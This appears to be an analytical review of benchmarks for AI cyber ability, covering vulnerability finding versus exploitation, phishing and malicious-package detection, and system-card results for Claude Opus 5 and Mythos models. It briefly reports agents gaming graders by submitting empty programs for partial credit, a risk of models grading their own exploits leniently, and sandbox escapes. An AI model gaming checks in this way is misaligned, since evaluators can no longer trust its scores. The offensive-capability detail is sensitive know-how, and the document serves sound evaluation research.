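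The lack of hints doesn't explain the zero either. Peng and colleagues mention it as one way their test was stricter, but GPT-5.2 scored above 60% on EVMbench without hints.

A better explanation is that Peng and colleagues set a harder exploitation task. EVMbench's test blockchain starts out clean, and agents get credit for taking part of the funds. Peng and colleagues instead used a copy of the real blockchain from just before each attack. Agents had to look up the state of other contracts, obtain the tokens they needed and finish with a net profit.

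Even so, other agents have succeeded under similar conditions. In their test on 405 contracts, Xiao, Killian and colleagues also used copies of real blockchains, required a profit and didn't tell agents what the flaw was. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were attacked after its training data ended. Cheng and colleagues later found that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit all 12 contracts in an updated set of attacks from 2026.

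The eight attempts those models had per contract don't explain the difference. With eight independent attempts, a success rate of 12% per attempt would exploit about 64% of contracts (1 − 0.88⁸). At the same rate, 110 single attempts would produce about 13 successes. Xiao and colleagues also gave their agents a million units of the blockchain's currency, information about the contract's balances and markets, and a tool for finding the best trades. This difference in preparation, or a technical problem in the test by Peng and colleagues, is a more likely explanation for the zero than a general inability to exploit new contracts.

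### What counts as detection

The benchmarks also differ in what an agent must do to "detect" a flaw. In CyberChainBench, which contains 541 real attacks, the agent receives a contract's address and has to name the vulnerable function and classify the flaw as one of five types. For exploitation, it receives the function and the flaw type and has to write a working attack. Its score is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100%.

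GPT-5.5 had the best score on both tasks, with 37.5% on detection and 43.7% on exploitation. But the task with the higher score varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.2% on detection and 20.2% on exploitation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.6% on detection and 36.6% on exploitation.

Requiring an exact answer makes detection look worse than it is, because an agent could understand a flaw well enough to exploit it and still get no credit for detecting it. GPT-5.5 named the right vulnerability type 56.4% of the time and the right function 50.8% of the time, but got both right only 37.5% of the time. The models' most common mistake was to label an error in a contract's own accounting as a vulnerability to price manipulation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is ambiguous.

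*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter test. It covers 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, and each flaw had earned its finder a reward. In the Detect task, an agent receives the code and a running copy of the system but no information about the flaw. It has to submit a working exploit, which normally counts if it succeeds on the current version and fails once one of the known flaws is patched.

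In one of the systems, for example, a missing permission check let a customer delete another customer's project. To pass Detect, an agent must submit a program that deletes a project. An agent that only points out the missing check and explains the danger fails. In the Exploit task, the agent also receives the full bug report and the test that its exploit must pass.

In the latest version of the paper, the best scores are 12.5% for Detect, 67.5% for Exploit and 90% for Patch, with up to three attempts at each task. These scores come from early-2025 models, so they are out of date as a measure of ability. The low Detect score also doesn't show that the models were poor judges, because an agent could fail by overlooking the flaw, by noticing it but being unable to exploit it, or by exploiting a real flaw that wasn't on the list. Some agents also refused. OpenAI's Codex with o3, which had the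 best Detect score, refused about 14% of the time across the benchmark.

There is some evidence that searching was a large part of the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues told agents only the general category of the weakness, the total rewards for the flaws the agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Knowing the category helps an agent decide where to look but helps little with writing an exploit.

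*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate standard for discovering a flaw, which requires an agent to produce an input that crashes the program. Its 920 tasks come from memory errors in 139 open-source projects. GPT-5.4 discovered the flaw in 67.9% of tasks. When it was given a crashing input and only had to patch the flaw, it succeeded in 87.1%.

Shi and colleagues had found a much larger gap with earlier models and concluded that discovery is the main bottleneck. But they compared discovery with patching, so we can't tell from their results whether discovery is harder than exploitation. The discovery score also partly measures generation, because the agent has to produce an input that triggers the crash.

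The spending limit for each task also affects the result. Claude Opus 4.6 found a crash in 39.7% of tasks with a $10 limit and in 66.3% without a limit. Some discovery scores are therefore low only because the agent ran out of budget.

### CyberBinGym

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied what attackers can learn from a security update. Once developers release a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program while many users are still running the old one. The AI agents received both versions as compiled programs, without source code or a description of the flaw. The 100 tasks came from 53 widely used projects.

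Two independent checks measured success. An agent recovered the flaw if it produced an input that triggered the expected failure in the old version but no failure in the new one. It exploited the program if it broke into a separate service running the old version and read a secret stored there.

| Agent | Recovered the flaw | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
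| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Refusals are unlikely to explain the low exploitation scores, because Wijayadi and colleagues ran the main experiments with safeguards disabled. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance. But the 88% depends heavily on having the new version for comparison. In a separate test on 20 tasks, Codex recovered 90% of the flaws when it had both versions and 55% when it had only the old one, and its exploitation rate dropped from 25% to 10%.

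Some of the flaws may allow only a crash, which would make them impossible for any agent to exploit. But 22 of the 100 programs were certainly exploitable, because at least one agent exploited each of them. Of those 22, Claude exploited six and only managed to crash 13. Impossible tasks therefore don't fully explain the gap between finding and exploiting, at least for Claude.

The programs in the main test also lacked some standard defences. The researchers took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with those defences switched on, and Codex then exploited only two. Part of that drop is probably chance, since an agent often fails when it repeats a task it has solved before. Still, the 20% figure likely overstates how often Codex could exploit a well-protected program.

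### Splitting success into finding and exploiting

An agent that starts without any information has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Its chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(finding the flaw) × P(exploiting it once found)

A model's overall success rate is its chance of finding a flaw multiplied by its chance of exploiting a flaw once found, so we can calculate any one of these numbers from the other two. On EVMbench, GPT-5.2 succeeded 65.2% of the time without hints and 95.7% with full hints. If the full hints amount to telling it the flaw, 95.7% is its chance of exploiting a flaw once found, and its chance of finding one is 0.652 / 0.957, or 68%. On CyberBinGym, Codex found 88% of the flaws and succeeded overall on 20%, so its chance of exploiting a flaw once found is 0.20 / 0.88, or 23%.

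| Test and agent | Overall success | Finding | Exploiting once found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68% (calculated) | 95.7% |
| BountyBench, Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 26% (calculated) | 47.5% |
| CyberBinGym, Codex with GPT-5.6 | 20% | 88% | 23% (calculated) |
| CyberBinGym, Claude Opus 5 | 6% | 85% | 7% (calculated) |

By these figures, perfect finding would raise GPT-5.2's success on EVMbench from 65% to 96%, and perfect exploitation only to 68%. On CyberBinGym, perfect finding would raise Codex's success from 20% to 23%, and perfect exploitation to 88%.

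These calculations assume, among other things, that hints tell an agent exactly what it would have learned by finding the flaw. If we count only the hint about the faulty mechanism, GPT-5.2's chance of exploiting a flaw once found is 76% and its chance of finding one is 62.5 / 76.4, or 82%, so exploitation is slightly the weaker of the two. EVMbench's results therefore don't establish whether discovery is the bottleneck, especially since they cover so few flaws. With 15 successes out of 23, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 81%. BountyBench has a similar problem with hints, because its bug reports include steps for reproducing the flaw, which an agent that found the flaw alone would have to work out.

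Another assumption is that the flaws an agent finds are no easier to exploit than the ones it misses. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. An agent finds all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, and it can exploit 90% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones. It finds and exploits 45 + 1 = 46 flaws. If we told it about all 100, it would exploit 45 + 5 = 50. Dividing 46 by 50 gives an estimate that the agent finds 92% of the flaws, but it actually finds 60%.

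Results from CyberGym-E2E suggest that this happens in practice, at least for patching. GPT-5.4 patched 97% of the flaws for which it had found a crash itself (65.9 / 67.9), compared with 87% of the flaws that researchers gave it. But the effect can't be large on EVMbench, because an agent has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so GPT-5.2 must have found at least 65% of the flaws.

For CyberBinGym, we also have to assume that the agent exploited the flaw it had recovered, but four times Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a different one. Its chance of exploiting the flaw it recovered is therefore probably below 23%. Leaving out flaws that nobody could exploit would raise the figure. Codex exploited 20 of the 22 programs known to be exploitable, or 91%, but that rate is too favourable because most of those programs are known to be exploitable only because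 Codex exploited them.

We can check the split between finding and exploiting by giving agents descriptions of the flaws in CyberBinGym. If finding is already close to perfect, a description should barely help. In a test on 50 tasks without descriptions, Codex recovered 90% of the flaws and exploited 24% of the programs, so perfect finding could have raised its exploitation rate only to about 27%. With descriptions, it exploited 20%, or two fewer tasks, which is probably chance. The hints on EVMbench, by contrast, raised GPT-5.2's score by 30 points.

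The type of software probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. An attack on a smart contract often uses the contract's own functions in a way its developers didn't intend, so an agent that understands the flaw may already know most of the attack. With a memory error, getting from a crash to control of the program is a separate problem. EVMbench also ensured that the flaws in its Exploit task were exploitable, while CyberBinGym required only a reproducible failure.

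A benchmark could avoid some of these assumptions by measuring all three quantities on the same flaws. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes such a benchmark, with 72 flaws in 12 software projects. In one mode, agents only look for the flaw, and in another, they receive a description of it and only write the exploit. In the third mode, they do both. If the product of the first two scores differed from the third, researchers would know that the simple split was incomplete.

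### Exploits that pass the checks but don't work

All of these exploitation scores depend on a check that the exploit is real. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined how badly a weak check can mislead. Three models wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. An exploit passed if it ran without an error and printed a success message. In half of the experiments, it also had to execute a line of code that an analysis tool had marked as dangerous.

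The researchers then checked the passing exploits against the known locations of the flaws. They report that 44% never reached the vulnerable code, which appears to be an average over six experiments. Of all 83 passing exploits, 40 (48%) never reached that code.

When the researchers read the exploits themselves, they judged 71.5% to be invalid. The paper is inconsistent about which exploits this percentage covers. The discussion applies it to those that had passed, while the abstract says the inspection covered both successful and failed ones. Some of the invalid exploits used a feature as its developers intended and presented the result as an attack. Others imitated the vulnerable code instead of running the real program. Some of the problem came from a second model, which had written the goal and success test for each flaw. A quarter of these descriptions had nothing to do with the actual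 flaw.

Requiring exploits to reach a marked line removed many bad ones and lowered the apparent success rate from 87% to 52%. Without the requirement, 52 exploits passed, and 22 of them reached the real flaw. With it, 31 passed and 21 reached the flaw, so the models produced about the same number of plausible exploits in both cases.

Errors of this size could reverse a comparison between finding and exploiting. Suppose a benchmark reported 45% for detection and 60% for exploitation, but 71.5% of the exploits that passed were invalid. The real exploitation rate would be 17%.

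We can't apply that correction to the benchmarks above, because most of them check the outcome instead of relying on a message that the exploit prints. EVMbench checks the balances, and BountyBench also runs the exploit against a patched version. These checks still need testing, because agents take advantage of gaps in them. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit to any attack program that compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty programs. In CyberBinGym, an agent could have obtained the secret by attacking the test environment instead of the program, so Wijayadi and colleagues read the agents' logs before accepting an exploit.

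## Tests of recognizing phishing, malicious code and intrusions

To recognize an attack, a model may have to judge an email, a software package or a series of log entries. The item may not contain enough information to judge it correctly, since a good phishing email can read exactly like a legitimate one and differ only in the sender's intent.

### Models that judge the phishing they write

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) found that four language models recognized phishing well, though often slightly less accurately than people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested both writing and recognition with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their software looked up each target online and had Claude write a personalized email. The link was clicked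 by 54% of recipients, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email.

Claude also rated how suspicious 381 emails were. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. According to the published figures, the ten phishing emails it missed were all among 53 everyday ones from online databases, so it caught all 301 that language models had written, including its own.

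The click rate depends on how careful people are, so these results don't mean that Claude judges better than it writes. Claude could also see the sender's address, which it often gave as a reason for suspicion, so it may not have needed to detect the deception from the text. 18 legitimate emails are too few to measure false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would flag none of the 18 about one time in 20.

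Rewording an email removes some of the clues in its text. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, took phishing emails that three models had caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional English. Of the 189 rewritten emails, Grok-3 missed none, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24, and GPT-4o missed 8, catching 96% of its own rewrites. Grok-3's perfect score is less impressive because it also flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in another part of the study.

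Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) found in *GuardPhish* that open models that could identify up to 96% of requests for phishing material still fulfilled many of them.

### Recall and false alarms

Models did much worse on a larger and harder test. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1,000 phishing emails around real malicious links, many of them on trusted services such as Google Docs. Eleven models then decided whether to follow or block the links in these emails and in 1,000 artificial legitimate emails. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over six sets of standing instructions that ranged from putting security first to putting efficiency first.

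| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 50 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% | 47 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 43 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 27 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 18 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 13 points |

Gemini missed 38% of the phishing emails it had written, but it still distinguished phishing from legitimate email better than the other ten models. The Claude models caught nearly all the phishing, largely because they also blocked most of the legitimate email.

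The instructions affected detection as much as the choice of model did. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails with one set of instructions and 97% with another. Recall measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can recognize.

Other recent tests also found high recall, but the number of false alarms varied. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compared Gemini, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and a detector called Jev. The four systems caught 92% to 98% of phishing emails, but 29% to 35% of the emails they flagged were legitimate. Models did better on text messages in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), where an existing detector running on ChatGPT-5.4 recognized 92.6% of phishing messages and 97.9% of legitimate ones.

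Most of these tests contain far more phishing than a real inbox. Hasan and colleagues also ran a test in which only 10% of the 200 emails were phishing. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o caught all of the phishing emails, and 76% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. If only 1% of the emails were phishing, about 22% of its alarms would be correct at the same rates.

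### A clue that attackers control

Litvak also tried to improve the models' performance by telling them what to look for. In one set of instructions, Litvak told them to check whether the sender's domain matched the linked domain, because the two often differ in phishing emails. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini's recall rose to 93.7%, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%.

The improvement depended on the choice of test emails. In 98.4% of the legitimate ones, the sender's domain matched the link's domain. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains, as when a colleague shares an online document, the model blocked 72%.

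An attacker can also make the sender's domain match the link's by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both. On 73 emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 30.1%. Grok's response to one of them described a web address as odd but discounted this because the domains matched.

With minimal instructions that did not tell them to rely on matching domains, the models caught 81% of the matched-domain emails on average. Telling a model which clue matters can therefore make it ignore other clues it would have used.

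Litvak then wrote instructions that allowed the models to block a suspicious email even if the domains matched, and used them to retest three models on ten emails that had fooled all three. Two models missed nine and the third missed seven. Some models described unfamiliar domains as established businesses, although they had no way to check. Litvak concludes that the models lacked information that better instructions couldn't supply, such as a domain's age. The ten emails were chosen because they had already fooled the models, so the results can't show how common this problem is. But the explanation is plausible, because a model can't work out from an email's text when a domain was registered.

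Some detectors collect such information themselves. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system that investigates a website before deciding whether it is a scam. The system's F1 score was 0.97 overall and 0.96 on five scam categories absent from its training data. The second score is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than most phishing tests provide, although a new category of scam may still share many clues with old ones. ReDence was built for this task, so its scores don't show how well a general model would do.

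### Malicious packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI, the registry for Python. Attackers upload packages that steal passwords or install other programs. A reviewer of these packages has to judge whether the code itself is an attack, rather than whether an outsider could exploit an accidental flaw in it.

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models with several prompts and settings. The models rarely missed a malicious package but often flagged safe ones. GPT-4.1 had an average F1 of 0.99, while the other models averaged between 0.40 and 0.70. The detection test used only 10 malicious packages and 93 safe ones, so small differences between scores mean little.

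In just over half of all combinations of model, prompt and setting, fewer than 50% of the alarms were correct. If a model caught all 10 malicious packages and also flagged 10 of the 93 safe ones, half of its alarms would be correct. With the same error rates on PyPI, where Ryan and colleagues estimate that there are about 73 safe packages for every malicious one, only about 11% would be correct.

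The malicious packages were real but already public, so the models may have seen them in training. The same problem affects older results, such as those in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), where GPT-4 flagged 2,089 of 2,180 malicious JavaScript packages.

High scores on known packages may not require much understanding of code. *MalGuard* (2025) trained traditional classifiers on features extracted from packages, and the best was almost as precise as GPT-3.5-turbo. Many known malicious packages must therefore share easily recognizable features.

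A fairer test would use packages that nobody has labelled yet. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) did this with a detector built on BERT, a much smaller language model. The detector scanned more than 900,000 newly published package versions over several months, and the researchers reviewed about 30 packages a day. The registries accepted all of the researchers' reports of malicious packages. This shows that such a detector can find new attacks, but nobody can measure its recall without also checking the packages it didn't flag.

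### Following an intrusion through logs

After a break-in, an analyst has to work out what the intruder did. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests part of this work with multiple-choice questions about malicious programs. The model reads a report from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a program and records the files it creates, the other programs it starts and its network traffic. Because the sandbox has already run the program, the model has to interpret the record rather than predict what the program would do. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that an answer counts as an exact match only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one.

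*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), requires more searching. An agent gets access to 57 tables of security logs and has to answer questions about an attack. The researchers built graphs that connect alerts with the things involved in them, then generated 7,542 questions. In each question, the agent gets one point in a graph as background and has to find another. It writes database queries and follows the links, so it has to generate a search before it can judge the evidence. *DiagChain* (2026) reports that strong models still have much room for improvement on this test, and that their performance varies with the length of the path and how much of the database they have to search.

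Both tests start from attacks that somebody has already identified. They measure whether a model can explain an attack, but not how often it would mistake ordinary activity for one.

### Writing detection rules

Large organizations record far too many events for a language model to read them all, so analysts write detection rules, short programs that pick out suspicious log entries. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write such rules. The researchers attacked isolated systems and collected one to three days of logs, which also contain harmless activity. An agent receives a description of what to detect, searches 37 public reports about attacks, explores the logs and submits a rule.

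In one of the easier tasks, the rule has to find log entries in which somebody passes a command to `at`, a Linux utility that schedules commands to run later. Intruders can use `at` to keep access to a machine. A harder task requires the agent to connect several administrative actions in a cloud service.

The final rule accounts for 65% of the score. A program checks whether the log entries that the rule finds match preset patterns, and a language model grades a second version of the rule in a standard format. The other 35% is for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model setups, with 0.637 out of 1. It earned 0.372 of the 0.65 points available for the final rule, or 57%.

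Defenders generate when they write rules, and attackers judge when they choose which flaw is worth exploiting. All four combinations therefore occur:

| | Generating | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | writing a phishing email or an exploit | picking the most convincing draft or the most useful flaw |
| Defence | writing a patch or a detection rule | flagging an email, a package or a log entry |

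A developer who weakened a model's ability to write security code in general could therefore make the model less useful to defenders, even if it still recognized attacks perfectly.

CTI-REALM gives the agent useful feedback by letting it run a draft detection rule on logs that contain the attack and then revise it. But the rule is scored on those same logs, so it could fit them well and still miss an intruder who achieves the same thing with a different command.

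The test also provides only weak evidence that models learn what to detect from the reports. Without the tools for finding reports, the five best models scored 0.077 to 0.150 points lower, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reports are essential for good rules. But most of the drop occurred because models without the tools automatically lost all their points for finding the right report. The quality of the final rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task description may already have contained most of what the models needed.

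### Surface clues and consequences

Changing how an item looks without changing what it would do can show whether a model relies on surface clues. Hasan and colleagues did something close to this by translating emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. A harmless email should stay harmless in translation, but Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other languages, and GPT-4o's rose from 10.0% to 13.7%. Awkward machine translation, which would also be a surface clue, may have made some emails look suspicious.

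Models that recognize malicious packages seem to use similar shortcuts. Ryan and colleagues had their models identify which of 47 signs of malice each malicious package contained. The models missed 29% of cases in which a package ran system commands, which a reader can see directly in the code. They missed 77% of cases in which harmful code waited for a particular condition, and 88% of cases in which a package contained harmless features as a disguise. They also tended to report a malicious download when they saw an ordinary command for fetching a file. Ryan and colleagues infer from these mistakes that the models match familiar patterns and don't trace what the program does. They didn't test this by changing the code, and some of the labels were wrong.

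The models also missed 75% of packages whose names imitated popular ones, but for a different reason. To spot the imitation, a model has to know which packages are popular, just as it may need to know an unfamiliar domain's age to judge it. Without such facts, a model could fail even if it reasoned perfectly about code.

Multi-step intrusions probably require the most reasoning about consequences, because each step can look like normal administration. In CTI-REALM, the average score was 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks, which require an agent to connect events from several logs. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since there were only eight cloud tasks and all of them were hard.

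Surface clues seem to be enough to recognize much everyday phishing and many known malicious packages. Recognizing polished phishing from a plausible domain often requires facts from outside the message. Working out what an attack would do matters most for code that hides its purpose and for intrusions made up of individually ordinary steps. Recognition in these cases is also most likely to depend on the knowledge an attacker uses.

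## Evidence from released models

Claude Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in July 2026 and deliberately did not train on cybersecurity tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it found vulnerabilities about as often as Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, but exploited them much less often. If leaving out this training caused the difference, developers would have an easy way to help defenders more than attackers.

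However, these are two different models, not two copies of one model trained with and without cybersecurity tasks. The tests also don't measure finding and exploiting as separately as the results suggest.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports several security evaluations of the model with safeguards switched off.

One test is based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually feeds automatically generated inputs to widely used open-source programs. The model receives one of about 830 entry points (the places where these inputs enter a program) and no hints about flaws. It must find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 1.0 for full control over which instructions the program runs next. Scores in between reflect increasing control over the program's memory, such as 0.8 for writing a value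 of the model's choice to an address of its choice.

The second evaluation uses Firefox 147, a version of the web browser in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found many crashes. The tested model receives these crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and makes five attempts from each category. To succeed, it must copy a secret file, which ordinary JavaScript code in a browser can't do. It gets half credit for controlling a register, a small slot where a processor keeps a value it is working on. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

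ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for the flaw. It covers 41 flaws, with ten runs for each. In half of the runs, the software prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early.

The table adds results for Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which came out in September.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
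|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, crash or better | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 98.0% or more |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

### Does Opus 5 find flaws as well as Mythos 5?

Anthropic concludes from the OSS-Fuzz results that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but not as good at developing exploits. The difference between 79.4% and 80.0% is only about five targets, which could easily be chance. The difference between 4 and 13 is harder to attribute to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20 if the models were equally able.

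On OSS-Fuzz, as in CyberGym-E2E, a model scores above zero only if it produces an input that crashes the program, and wrongly suspecting harmless code along the way doesn't lower its score. The evaluation therefore compares two kinds of generation: writing a crashing input, which is fairly easy, and writing a full exploit, which is much harder. It doesn't measure how well a model tells vulnerable code from safe code.

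The three strongest models may also have reached the limit of what the test can measure. The shares of targets they crashed are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, and Mythos 5.1, the best at exploiting, has the lowest. If the remaining fifth of the targets are extremely hard to crash, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could differ considerably in their ability to find flaws and still get the same score. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for the best models to improve, and suggested that Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test might come closest. Anthropic has already dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, because the best models score close to the maximum.

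Stronger models seem to find more flaws where many remain. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports this from a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in November 2026. Anthropic also reported that month that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

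Anthropic draws the same conclusion from a Firefox test, in which Opus 5 got at least half credit in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This doesn't show that they find flaws equally well, because the test gives them the crashes. Half credit is for controlling a register, an early stage of exploitation, so the result means that Opus 5 starts exploits nearly as often as Mythos 5. It finishes them less often, completing the exploit in 60% of the trials in which it got at least half credit, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.

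The Firefox test involves some judging, because a model has to work out which crashes it can develop into an exploit, and that choice can affect the score a lot. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, produced 181 full exploits in the April version of the test. That is a rate of 72% if there were 250 trials, as in the later version. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the April results, the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic excluded the two easiest flaws. The share of trials with at least partial success stayed at about 85%.

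Most of Mythos Preview's full exploits therefore came from two flaws. If the same is true of the later models, the difference between 52.4% and 88.4% may largely reflect how reliably they recognize and use those two flaws, rather than how well they exploit flaws in general.

### One difference or two

Even if both OSS-Fuzz scores are accurate, Opus 5 might not lack any particular attacking skill. Suppose one model completes each step of a task 98% of the time and another does so 99% of the time. They would succeed at about 90% and 95% of five-step tasks, but only about 13% and 37% of 100-step tasks. A small difference in general reliability can therefore make two models look almost equal at causing crashes and far apart at writing exploits.

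ExploitGym provides some support for this explanation. In each of its 869 tasks, an agent gets the source code of a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn the flaw into unauthorized code execution. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 when each has two hours per task but falls behind when each has six. Both models are given the triggering input, so the ability to find flaws can't explain why the gap grows. Mythos 5 seems to make better use of long attempts.

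Those scores depend partly on a model's judgment. Agents sometimes break into a program through a different flaw from the one they received, so a model checks whether each successful exploit used the right one. In Anthropic's tests, the model being tested does this check itself. The benchmark's makers compared this kind of check with experts' reviews, but a model that is lenient towards its own work could still raise its score.

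The size of the exploitation gap also depends on the test. Opus 5 achieved full control on about a third as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 (4 against 13). It produced 59% as many full exploits on Firefox (131 against 221) and 75% as many on ExploitBench. ExploitBench also measures how many of 16 steps towards full control a model completes. In the runs with reminders to keep trying, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. The summary "finds almost as well but exploits less well" therefore fits the OSS-Fuzz results but describes the ExploitBench results much less accurately.

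### Exploit writing improved without cyber training

Opus 4.6, an older model, shows the gap between finding and exploiting flaws more clearly. It found the Firefox flaws itself, but Anthropic reports that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Since the same model did both tasks with the same flaws, a difference between models or sets of flaws can't explain the gap.

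Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that Opus 5 improved anyway. Between these two models, the rate of full exploits on Firefox rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, and the number on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's security skills to general improvements in ability. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly considers the security abilities it first saw in Claude Mythos a byproduct of better autonomy, reasoning and coding.

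To write an exploit, a model has to understand a large program, keep track of the program's memory, run experiments and correct its own mistakes over many hours. Developers train models to do all of this for ordinary programming, so leaving attack tasks out of training removes only part of what a model needs.

Withholding the training may still have slowed the improvement, but the comparison with Mythos 5 can't show by how much. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploitation as deliberate. But Mythos 5 may simply be the stronger model for long, difficult work. It launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Opus 5 costs half as much. To isolate the effect of cyber training, we would need an otherwise identical version of Opus 5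 that had received it.

The gap between the Opus and Mythos lines had closed by September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every security evaluation in the document. If Anthropic again held back cyber training, the resulting delay was about two months. If it did not, the results are not evidence about the effect of withholding that training. In either case, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what later models can do.

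### Attacks on whole networks

The tests above mostly involve memory errors in single programs. AISI instead put early versions of Opus 5 inside three simulated networks and gave them a goal, such as stealing data. It concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they had access.

Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a company network called "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts, a result comparable to those of the two Mythos models. On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. On an industrial network called "Cooling Tower", it got further on average than Mythos 5 but didn't finish.

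These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can probably make progress without building a difficult memory exploit. That may be why Opus 5 did well on them and worse on Firefox. However, nobody defends the simulated networks, and three is a small sample.

CyScenarioBench also tests multi-stage attacks, using simulated networks with monitoring that responds to the attacker. It shows a larger gap. On nine challenges, Opus 4.8 completed 24.4% of attempts, Opus 5 completed 33.7%, and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. The evidence on whole attacks is mixed, but neither test suggests that a model without cyber training is safe to give to attackers.

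### Trying to reduce cyber ability directly

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 later described Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

That difference isn't evidence that the attempt worked, because Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 differ from Opus 4.7 in many ways. A proper test would compare two versions of Opus 4.7, one trained with the intervention and one without, and score finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately. "Differentially" here contrasts cyber abilities with general ones, so an intervention could succeed by that definition and still make the model worse at reviewing code.

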